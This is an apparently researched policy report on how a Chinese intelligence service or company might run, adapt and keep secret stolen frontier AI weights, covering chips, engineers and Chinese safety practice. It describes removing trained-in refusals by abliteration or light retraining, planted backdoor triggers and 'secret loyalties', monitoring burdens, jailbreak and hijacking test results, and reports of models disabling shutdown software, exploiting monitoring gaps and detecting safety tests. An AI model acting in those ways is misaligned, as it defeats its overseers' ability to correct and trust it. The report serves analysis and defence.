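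If the state wanted new chips, it would compete with the companies for them. DeepSeek has already asked officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026). An order of a few hundred chips for an intelligence service would hardly affect Huawei's other customers, but a sudden order for 20,000 would delay some company's data center, and that company would want to know why.

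### American export rules

American export rules affect the companies' spare capacity more than they affect a small secret installation. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control office, used to presume that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed exporters to get them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters must confirm that the chips won't go to military or military-intelligence users and describe how the buyer will stop such users from reaching the chips remotely. A company that ran a stolen model for the PLA on licensed H200s would therefore risk its future supply.

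BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centers abroad, where Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license or risk future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what social media users see. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

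The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s at one data center or across several linked ones. That would be enough for 900 to 9,000 copies of a 5-trillion-weight model. But a Chinese intelligence service would be unlikely to put stolen American weights in a foreign data center whose owner now has to investigate its customers.

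The rule matters more for its indirect effect on companies that lose computing power abroad. They will need more of their chips in China for themselves, so they will have fewer to lend to the state. The rule also formally abolished a Biden-era export classification for AI model weights, though that classification would have done little to stop a hacker.

### Getting the model to run properly

Frontier developers write their software for particular chips. Anthropic, for instance, runs its models partly on chips designed by Google and Amazon. An operator in China may have Nvidia or Huawei chips instead, and would need engineers to adapt the stolen model to them and check that it still works as intended.

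*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes this work with two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Huawei chips. Both models ran correctly only after twelve changes to the software that Huawei's platform uses to serve models. The chips sometimes failed under heavy load with error codes that were almost useless for diagnosis. Yu set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it broke.

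Some of the worst faults caused no crash. In one, the software merged several streams of numbers that should have stayed separate as they passed between groups of chips, which silently corrupted the model's answers. Yu recommends comparing the model layer by layer with a trusted version running on other hardware, but thieves may not have one. If the developer offers the model to the public, the thieves could compare their copy's answers with those of the developer's service, but the developer might notice the test prompts.

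Yu's service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time, and its total output fell at six. Huawei's engineers ran 120 streams on every chip. The difference suggests that a team without expert help could do much worse than a tenth of the ideal speed. However, the comparison isn't fair, because the chips, models and tasks were different, and Yu calls the measurements coarse. Yu also expects later software to fix several of the faults.

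*GLM-5* describes closer cooperation, in which Z.ai worked with the makers of seven Chinese chip platforms to adapt its model. On Huawei's chips, the engineers combined 13 small processing steps into one and let the chips calculate while fetching data from memory. Engineers at DeepSeek and Huawei have similar experience, and an intelligence service that borrowed a few of them could save months.

The operator also needs scaffolding, the software that manages a model's work on long tasks. Z.ai tested GLM-5 on finding obscure facts on the web, using the same weights with different scaffolding. The model scored 55.3% when it kept all its earlier search results in view and 62% when the software removed older ones. A more elaborate version that sometimes cleared the history and started again reached 75.9%. Public agent software would give an operator a starting point, and DataExa already sells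 a military version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

Conventional retraining needs much more hardware than running the model. It keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, because it also stores the corrections and their history. A 5-trillion-weight model would need 80,000 gigabytes, or about 1,000 chips, plus memory for the text being processed. A lighter method, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, might need little more memory than running the model. That would probably be enough to remove refusals or teach the model Chinese military terms. Teaching it to work better as an agent takes more effort. Z.ai, for example, built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software problems in nine programming languages.

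### Who employs the engineers

The engineers with this experience work mostly at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and similar companies, which pay very well. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised a research job at up to 1.54 million yuan a year, over $200,000. The security services can offer job security and a sense of patriotic duty, but civil service pay is far lower, and the secrecy they require is a serious drawback for researchers who want to publish or travel.

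People at the top of the profession move easily between companies, universities and state laboratories. WireScreen (2026) traced the careers of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft. Those 16 now lead or advise start-ups, large technology companies and research institutes, and none is among the policymakers in the group. The study doesn't show where the engineers who keep clusters running have worked, but it suggests that the state could find people with suitable experience close to its own laboratories.

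The PLA is better able than the MSS to use its own staff. NUDT trains computer scientists as officers and has built some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But military units buy finished systems from companies such as DataExa for most practical AI work.

The best information about the security services' contractors comes from hundreds of documents leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a hacking company with offices in Shanghai and Chengdu. They included contracts, product brochures, lists of victims and years of staff chats, some of them complaining about low pay. I-Soon worked for the police, the MSS and the PLA. It sometimes hacked foreign governments on request, and sometimes stole data first and then looked for an agency to buy it.

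American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers in March 2025. They said the company had sold to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police, and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. They said it had also sold a password-cracking system and taught police officers to hack for themselves.

So the security services are used to paying small companies for skills they lack, and a bureau can do this without building its own department. But i-Soon's skills were in hacking. Nothing in the leak suggests it could have run a frontier model on hundreds of chips, and a company that sells email accounts for a few tens of thousands of dollars could hardly afford the hardware. A contractor like i-Soon could plausibly steal the weights or be an end user of the model, but a bureau would need to hire an AI company to run it.

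### Could coding agents replace the engineers?

Coding agents could do a lot of this work. Adapting a model to new chips involves reading error messages, writing small fixes and testing them repeatedly, which suits an agent. The operator could begin with an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Yu says takes up about 300 gigabytes when compressed. Once the stolen model was running, even slowly, it could help improve the software used to run it.

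The agents would still need someone to decide what counts as a correct result. If the test only checks that the model starts and writes fluent sentences, an agent could pass it and leave in the kind of silent fault that Yu found. Comparing the results with those of a slow but trusted version of the model would solve much of this problem. A security-minded operator might also hesitate to let a stolen American model write code for the facility that is supposed to contain it.

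Yu wrote the field study alone, so a small team can probably get a modest model running even without much help from agents. A much larger model of unfamiliar design might need ten or twenty good engineers, and agents could reduce that to a handful. Agents can't replace missing chips, although they might get more out of the ones available. As agents improve, a service's independence will depend more on its hardware and less on how many engineers it can hire.

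### What a service could do alone

With about 100 chips, one intelligence service could use a stolen model for hacking and for reading its most valuable files. The DeepSeek figures suggest that 82 H800s running a 5-trillion-weight model could read a terabyte of stolen text in about two months under ideal conditions. The service could first use a smaller model to pick out the interesting parts. It might need outside engineers for a few weeks, but not another organization's data center.

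About 1,000 chips would be enough to run hundreds or thousands of copies of the model searching software for flaws, or to retrain it fully. They would cost around $30 million, less than NUDT's cluster cost. MSS headquarters, the Cyberspace Force or NUDT could probably manage this without help, but a provincial bureau probably could not. The threshold at which a service has to borrow machines is therefore probably between 1,000 and 4,000 chips, judging by the largest military contract on public record. It is higher if the services have large secret data centers.

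Monitoring the population would exceed that threshold. Reading a billion short messages a day with the full model would take about 2,000 chips at ideal speed and 20,000 at a tenth of that speed. At the upper end, the state would need a telecom company's data center. AI research with 200,000 copies would take at least 16,000 chips and perhaps ten times as many, so the state would have to do it at one of the largest technology companies or in a new national project. Smaller models would need fewer chips for all of this work, and a 10-trillion-weight model would need roughly twice as many.

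China Mobile would not become the operator just by renting the MSS a locked hall. It is less clear who the operator would be under an arrangement like the army's contract with Paratera. The military user sends in jobs and decides what the model does, but the supplier's administrators control the machines. Those administrators could always switch the model off, and they might be able to copy the weights unless the user kept the model encrypted even while it was running.

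The need for repairs could decide which organization operates the model in practice. A system as fragile as Yu's needs someone on call who can change the software and restart it. If the intelligence service has nobody who can do that, it will have to give the company's engineers access to the model. Those engineers may soon be choosing which jobs run first and which safeguards to switch off when the machines are overloaded, which would mean the company is operating the model together with the intelligence service.

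## Why might the spies keep the weights to themselves?

An intelligence service that can run a stolen model on a hundred chips doesn't have to tell anyone else about it. Telling others could expose the theft, which might bring retaliation and make the next theft harder. Keeping sole control would also raise the service's standing. Finally, the model might contain a trap set by its maker, which is a reason to keep it isolated.

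Intelligence officers limit who sees stolen material so that the victim doesn't discover the theft or the method, a practice called source protection. In the Second World War, the Allies did this on a huge scale to protect Ultra, their intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, and historians know a good deal about what they gave up to do so.

### Recognition by the owner

Banerjee's warning that a developer could recognize its stolen model applies to public releases. It matters much less when only a few dozen analysts can reach the model, because the developer can't query it. The main danger is then people, and each new user is another person who could reveal the theft. Vetrov told France what the KGB was stealing, and i-Soon's contracts and staff chats ended up on the internet.

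The fear that someone will recognize the stolen model practically rules out a public product and favors limiting access to a few users, but those users could work at a company as well as at a spy agency. A company is probably the riskier place to run it, because it sells models of its own and American developers already watch Chinese companies closely for signs of copying.

### Retaliation and the next theft

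According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, states caught attacking American companies face diplomatic consequences and risk retaliation. States also have a limited supply of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, and may not want to waste them. A victim that discovers a theft can usually block the method used, too. In his post on weight theft, Banerjee mentions that attackers might get only "one chance" before AI companies tighten their security, but he doubts it because security is hard.

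The record of Chinese hacking supports his doubt. Between 2009 and 2015, the United States publicly named Chinese hackers increasingly often. The lull after the 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama was short, and *Here to stay*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes a considerable increase in the volume and sophistication of hacking from 2016. Exposure seems to have changed who did the hacking more than how much of it there was.

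A weight thief also has less to lose from being discovered than a codebreaker. If the Germans had learned about Ultra, they could have changed their ciphers and the Allies would have lost the source, whereas a state caught with stolen weights still has them. Secrecy does protect its chance of stealing the next model, which matters most to a state that plans to keep up by stealing repeatedly. A state that wants one big boost to its own AI research has less reason to keep the theft secret.

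### The rules for Ultra

Britain's codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London. Its staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), a lecture by an official historian who had worked there. Very few people outside Bletchley were allowed to read what the codebreakers produced.

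Under the British rules, which the War Department (1943) accepted for American officers, Ultra normally went only to the commanders of armies and air forces, their personal representatives, and their senior intelligence and operations officers. They had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. A commander who wanted a lower unit to act had to write an ordinary order that left out the exact time and place of the enemy's operation. He could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed only if he had also sent out reconnaissance. A "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

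Hinsley says that in the Mediterranean, before anyone attacked an enemy supply ship, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a signal that the enemy could intercept. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25.

A later version for the Pacific and Asia, the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), said that no officer was entitled to Ultra because of his post alone, and an officer who left his post lost his access. Special security officers at each American headquarters deciphered the messages, delivered them and kept a list of everyone with access. They took security instructions from Washington and answered to the local commander only for administration and discipline.

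### What the secrecy cost

The rules slowed the Allies, added work and made them miss some opportunities. A postwar US Army review, now in the NSA's records, collects the experiences of the American officers who handled Ultra at field headquarters in Europe. Army headquarters near the front had to use a very secure hand cipher, although a team with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as many messages. The rule dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun a headquarters, and it stayed in force after that danger had largely passed. Where ground and air headquarters shared one delivery unit, some messages may have arrived too late to use.

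Choosing who could read Ultra was difficult too. Some commands had cleared officers who had little use for it and left out others who needed it. In Normandy, an intelligence officer without access heard that a captured German pilot's unit was based near a town called Essay. He knew only of an airfield at Lessay and recommended bombing it immediately. An officer with access remembered a message that placed German fighters at Essay, and he stopped the attack in time.

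Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bomber force, wasn't cleared for Ultra either. He resisted orders to bomb oil plants, and the historian Frederick Taylor argues that he did so partly because he didn't know how good the intelligence behind the orders was.

Hiding the source could also mean extra bombing. When the Americans learned from Ultra that two German ammunition factories were important, they destroyed them and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover. In other cases secrecy caused little delay. Early one morning, a message reported German vehicles in woods near Marburg. A reconnaissance pilot confirmed the report, fighter-bombers attacked, and by the end of the day the Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles.

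Deutsch concluded in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* (1978) that the missed opportunities to use Ultra were too rare and trivial to have prolonged the war. He included failures of every kind, not just those due to secrecy, and many files were still closed when he wrote. Hinsley estimates that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years, so it was evidently still very useful under the secrecy rules.

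American officers still disagreed about the rules after the war. STANCICC's *Security Regulations* (1946), a report by a subcommittee on signals intelligence, records that four officers thought the ban on risking the source for a brief advantage was too absolute. They pointed out that commanders often can't know beforehand whether an advantage will be brief. A colonel and a lieutenant colonel objected that relaxing it at all would lead to many ill-considered uses.

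### Standing, budgets and rival services

Controlling a secret brings influence. Deutsch thinks that reading Ultra gave Churchill more influence over his generals, most of whom knew less about the wider war. A lower-ranking American officer suggested that he and his colleagues should brief new readers of Ultra themselves, partly because it would raise their prestige. The head of an intelligence service with the only copy of a frontier model could similarly decide which ministries got help from it.

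But hoarding the weights may not win the spies a bigger budget. Bletchley grew because Churchill backed it, and commanders came to value Ultra when they saw it work. When an Ultra officer joined the US Ninth Army in France, he reported that the army's estimates of German strength in Brest were 50% too low. A count of prisoners proved him right within a week, and the NSA review describes the army's leaders as a receptive audience from then on. A service that shows nobody what its model can do will struggle to justify buying more chips.

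The MSS's most likely rival for a stolen model is the PLA. According to MERICS, Chinese cyber espionage began in the PLA, whose units often stole commercial secrets as well as military and political ones. In 2015 Xi gathered the PLA's space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units into a Strategic Support Force. The PLA then focused more on preparing for combat, while the MSS guided a loose network of contractors, front companies and universities that did much of the spying. In 2024 Xi broke up the Strategic Support Force and created the Cyberspace Force. There is little public evidence of how that changed espionage, and no clear sign that commercial spying has moved back to the PLA.

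If this division of labor still holds, the MSS or one of its contractors is more likely to steal a company's weights, and the PLA is more likely to ask for a copy. The two services have reasons to compete for money and Xi's attention, but there is little evidence that they feud. MERICS describes Chinese groups passing hacking methods to one another in campaigns such as Titan Rain, which targeted British and American defense technology in 2005. But a service loses less by sharing a hacking method than by giving up sole control of a frontier model.

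Even less is known about rivalry among the MSS's provincial bureaus. Many hackers work through shell companies loosely tied to a regional branch, and i-Soon sold to dozens of MSS and police bureaus. That looks like a market with many separate buyers, who might want to keep stolen weights from one another, but it doesn't prove that they do.

MERICS thinks the government now has firm control over its hackers overall. It also suggests that the MSS may control some groups less than it would like, since APT41 has stolen for its own profit. An MSS bureau that kept its weights secret from the PLA might therefore not know that its own contractor had kept a copy.

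### Fear of a planted trap

A stolen model might be dangerous to its new owner. Banerjee and Aarne describe models that behave normally until they encounter a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that they are working for a particular government. The model might then start writing insecure software. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about "secret loyalties" in future models, which would pursue someone else's interests without needing a trigger. They focus on outside attackers and disloyal insiders, but a developer could plant such behavior far more easily because it controls all of the training.

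To guard against hidden behavior in a model, Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the computers used for training, auditing the training data, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use. A thief with only the weights can do just the last two. Tests may never hit the trigger for the behavior, so a careful operator would have to assume that something could be wrong with the model. The operator would want to keep it off other networks, where it could do damage or contact its maker.

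A developer has a strong reason not to put a harmful trap in its model, because its own customers use the same model. If the trap went off by mistake, or a researcher found it, the scandal could ruin the company. A harmless marker that identifies the model would be much less risky. Still, the thieves can't be sure the model has no trap, and Weiss's account of doctored chips in Soviet equipment would give them a reason to worry.

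Isolating the model doesn't remove all the risk, because it could write flawed software that somebody then installs elsewhere. Nor does the risk make spies the best operators, since a company can isolate the model too and has more people who know how to test it. Fear of a trap is a good reason to quarantine the weights for a while, but a weaker reason to keep them from AI companies permanently.

### Why a kept secret loses value

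A service that keeps the weights can still use them for hacking and for reading stolen files. It mainly gives up their value for AI research, which falls quickly. Suppose a stolen model starts out ten months ahead of anything the public can download, in line with the estimate by Bengio and colleagues. If the service spends five months testing the model and debating who may know about it, half the lead is gone before an AI company sees it. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts they would be worth much if open models were only a couple of months behind.

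Some uses of a stolen model would last longer than others, just as some decrypts stay useful longer than others. Hinsley says decrypts of everyday German operational messages were no use after a week, but decrypts of messages between Berlin and its top commanders could still be valuable a few weeks later. A stolen model's advantage in finding software flaws would probably fade first, because other models would soon find the same flaws and companies would fix them. Engineers could learn from the model's architecture for longer.

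*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a lecture by Hinsley (1992), describes a rare exception that the British made to their own rules in July 1942, when Rommel's army was threatening Cairo. They let codebreakers in Cairo decrypt one especially valuable series of German messages, so that commanders would get the results sooner.

### Letting in outsiders, and orders from above

A service can also bring outsiders into the secret. Only two of the roughly 28 officers who handled Ultra at American commands in Europe were career soldiers, and most of the others had been lawyers. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley, yet the public didn't learn about Ultra until the 1970s. Company engineers could presumably keep a secret too, and the Chinese state already restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff. It would be harder to stop them from talking to former colleagues at rival companies,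 since people in Chinese AI change jobs easily.

Ultra did leak, though not to the Germans. In 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley gave decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London, and the British found out only after the war. Keeping the list of readers short didn't stop him, because he worked where the codebreakers produced the decrypts. A service that limits who may query a stolen model has the same weakness if it doesn't watch the engineers who run it.

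Political leaders can overrule a cautious service. In 1941 Churchill sent General Wavell, his commander in the Middle East, the full text of a decrypted message instead of the usual summary. Finest Hour (2011), a journal about Churchill, explains that he thought it crucial for Wavell to know precisely what the Germans were planning. Churchill also wanted to tell the Soviets more than the Ultra authorities thought safe, and Hinsley describes a constant tussle over how much to send.

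Churchill could make these decisions because he saw the decrypts himself. Xi has the power to order a transfer, but he can't use it if the MSS hasn't told him about the weights. If he hears about the model only from the MSS, he may also underestimate what an AI company could do with it.

### Sealed teams, restricted access and distilled results

Rather than give the weights to a company, the service could bring a few of the company's engineers into its own building, much as Bletchley recruited mathematicians from universities. The service would keep the only copy and gain the skills it lacked. The company would lose good people, perhaps for years, and might get nothing in return. A sealed team would suit testing, hacking and intelligence analysis, but it could do only limited AI research without the company's chips and training data.

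A restricted service would let approved users elsewhere send questions to the model over a closed network. This is closest to the Ultra system, in which security officers delivered the messages and controlled the copies. More people would benefit, but the service would need more chips, and the PLA might still demand its own copy of the weights so that the MSS couldn't see its questions about war plans.

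The service could also share only what the model produced, such as research findings, training data or a smaller model distilled from the stolen one. Similarly, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Britain sent Moscow summaries of decrypted messages and said the information came from high-ranking German officers through Switzerland. Kurchatov likewise passed on stolen ideas as his own.

People have trouble judging intelligence when they don't know its source. Deutsch notes that Stalin dismissed warnings of the German attack in 1941, partly because he distrusted anything from the West. An AI company is in a better position than Stalin or East German engineers with stolen blueprints, because it can test whether training data from an unnamed source improves its model. But it still couldn't use the stolen model directly to speed up its own research.

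A service could combine these arrangements, with a sealed team running the model, a few hackers and analysts sending it questions, and companies receiving only distilled results. The service would still be the operator, though it might share that role with the borrowed engineers. This setup would be much harder to sustain if the leadership wanted many thousands of copies for AI research.

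## How does safety practice differ between Chinese AI companies, the army and the security services?

Chinese AI companies publish few safety tests, and outside testers keep finding gaps in their models' safeguards. The army has general principles for military AI, but little is public about how its units apply them. The security services have warned the public about AI, but almost nothing is known about how they would run a dangerous model. Even for the companies, the evidence covers only their public conduct, and they might behave differently if they secretly ran a stolen model.

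### What comes with the weights

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, distinguishes between model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into a model's weights, and system-level safeguards, which are filters the developer runs around the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared American models that had both kinds switched on with GLM-5.2, which had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into it because CAISI had downloaded the weights and was running them itself. Anyone who stole Claude's weights would also be running them without the developer's filters, and would lose whatever part of the American models' lead in these tests came from system-level safeguards.

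One method of removing trained-in refusals, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers. This reveals a pattern associated with refusing, which a small edit to the weights can suppress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee wants to reduce American reliance on Chinese models, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the figure is plausible. A larger stolen model would cost more to alter, though probably far less than the chips needed to run it.

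Careless retraining could also damage habits from post-training that an operator would want to keep, such as stopping when told to or admitting that a task has failed. *Red Lines* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Party probably considers sensitive. This may be a side effect of political training. An operator that retrained a stolen model to follow the Party's line on Taiwan would therefore need to test again whether the model writes secure code.

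The operator has to build everything else from scratch, including limits on who can log in, rules about which networks the model can reach, and a way to monitor what it does. Monitoring takes a lot of work even for a small installation. Twenty copies working nonstop at 20 tokens per second each would produce about 35 million tokens a day, or roughly 26 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 200 people. In practice, another model has to do most of the monitoring, and an AI company is more likely than an army unit to have engineers who have built such a system.

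### What the companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated them, according to China Daily. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and can't do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed the commitments in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on the risks of frontier models, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed separate international commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them.

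Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine of those results were available by the day of release. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and the count presumably gives minor models the same weight as flagships.

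For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts, including the head of a Beijing AI safety institute, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to early June. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. None of the companies did well. The table shows the grades of the three Chinese companies and of Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade.

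| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

Nationality alone doesn't explain these grades. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms. But none of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with one.

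The index also attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to safety leadership of their own. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, similarly found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation, not a research priority. If that is right, a company may have little reason to continue safety work on a secret project that the regulations don't cover. Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories less computing power for safety tests. They may be right, but Chinese companies also want the restrictions lifted.

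Some Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in the second half of 2026. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a new safety department and Moonshot curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization.

### How Chinese models perform in tests

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, whether the testers made them directly or used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks, of up to 300 turns each, that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

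*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's model did not stop it from developing attacks. In ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished all 32 steps once.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent works for the attacker. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. That is a big improvement over DeepSeek's agents, which CAISI had earlier found were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, according to *Red Lines*. Resistance to hijacking would matter a great deal to an intelligence service, because victims might have planted instructions in the stolen files its agents read.

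*Red Lines* also describes safeguards that didn't last. On a benchmark of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6% between releases, and that of ByteDance's models from 96% to 7%, as the companies moved to models that reason at length before answering. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks revealed the problem. CNAS, the think tank that published *Red Lines*, interprets this as a sign that the companies patched their models to match published scores. Another possibility is that training the models to reason had weakened their refusals and nobody had checked. Either way, the companies apparently fixed the problem only because outsiders had exposed it, and a secret model would have no outside testers.

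CNAS argues for tougher American policy on Chinese AI, and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. CAISI's results are more useful as evidence because it describes its methods in detail and reports where the Chinese models did well.

Concordia AI is based in China and also tests American models. Its risk index combines how capable a model is with how well it is safeguarded. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of its 2025 results, reports that the highest score on the index had risen 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control over the previous year. Scores for GPT and Claude models stayed low. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, though some of that rise may reflect greater capability more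 than weaker safeguards.

In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Such results may also be too favorable. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research showing that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being tested. A stolen American model might also detect its new operator's tests.

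### State laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more detailed work on severe AI risks than any other Chinese state body. In July 2025, it published a framework with Concordia AI that covers seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models that deceive their operators and models that copy themselves. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the developer should stop developing or deploying the model. The laboratory then tested recent frontier models and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red line.

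Those tests are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so it is not a fully independent judge of the state laboratories. Still, the laboratory has studied the questions that matter to anyone about to run a stolen model, and its staff would be an obvious choice to test one.

The laboratory can't make other organizations follow its advice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, expertise in testing models and the authority to act often belong to different bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, also tests models, but it invites companies to join its program, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *Red Lines* reports that CAICT publishes only brief, anonymous results.

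Official views about the worst risks are also mixed. A November 2025 issue of AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. By September 2026, however, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biology, according to Concordia AI.

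### What Chinese AI rules cover

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The rules would therefore not cover a stolen model in a closed facility, whoever ran it. The government's registry likewise covers public-facing products, which must pass a security assessment before release.

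Even for public models, Chinese regulators focus on information security and politically sensitive content more than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, Asia Society reports. ChinaTalk wrote in July that the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities. Registration with regulators is therefore weak evidence that a company knows how to handle a dangerous model.

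Research ethics rules could in principle cover even a company that retrains a stolen model in private. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes measures from April 2026 that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects. But a company doing secret work for the MSS would be very unlikely to show it to committee members who weren't cleared to know about the theft.

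Separate rules cover secret and military systems. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires systems that handle classified information to pass an inspection before use, and forbids connecting them to the internet without approved protection. These rules are meant to stop leaks, but they would also make it harder for a misbehaving model to reach the outside world. They don't require anyone to test what the model might do.

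Xi said in July 2026 that people must ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to ChinaTalk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns that "control" has other meanings in Chinese politics too, but thinks Xi would certainly also want to avoid an AI system going rogue. Several Chinese experts told Webster that because Chinese models are about six months behind, American companies would probably encounter extraordinary new dangers first, giving Beijing time to react. An operator of a newly stolen frontier model would lose most of that time, because it would be running the same model as the Americans with much less knowledge of how it behaves.

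### The army

PLA writers worry about AI that fails in combat. In a 2024 study for CSET, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI and found defense experts concerned about poor data, vulnerable networks, and weak testing and standards. Experts at an army academy have criticized how one DeepSeek model assigns targets. Commanders want weapons and planning tools that work, so these concerns would probably persist in a secret project. They are narrower than concern about loss of control, because a model can perform well in every exercise and still hide what it is doing.

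Since February 2022, PLA rules have required new equipment to go through performance tests, operational tests and checks in service, according to state media summaries. It is unclear whether a language model on an intelligence unit's servers counts as equipment. The PLA has also restricted where some AI can be used. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an experimental "AI commander" that a PLA college used in simulated war games but confined to the laboratory, because the Party reserves real command for people it trusts. Although this restriction is about political authority, it would also limit the damage from a faulty model.

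Recent PLA purchase requests suggest less patience. They commonly set deadlines of three to six months, which CSET's researchers interpret as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. Some requests were for software to support tactical decisions such as targeting. A few months leave little time for testing if the supplier also has to build the software. However, a prototype may never be deployed, and the requests are poor evidence of how units test what they receive, because they show what the army wants to buy.

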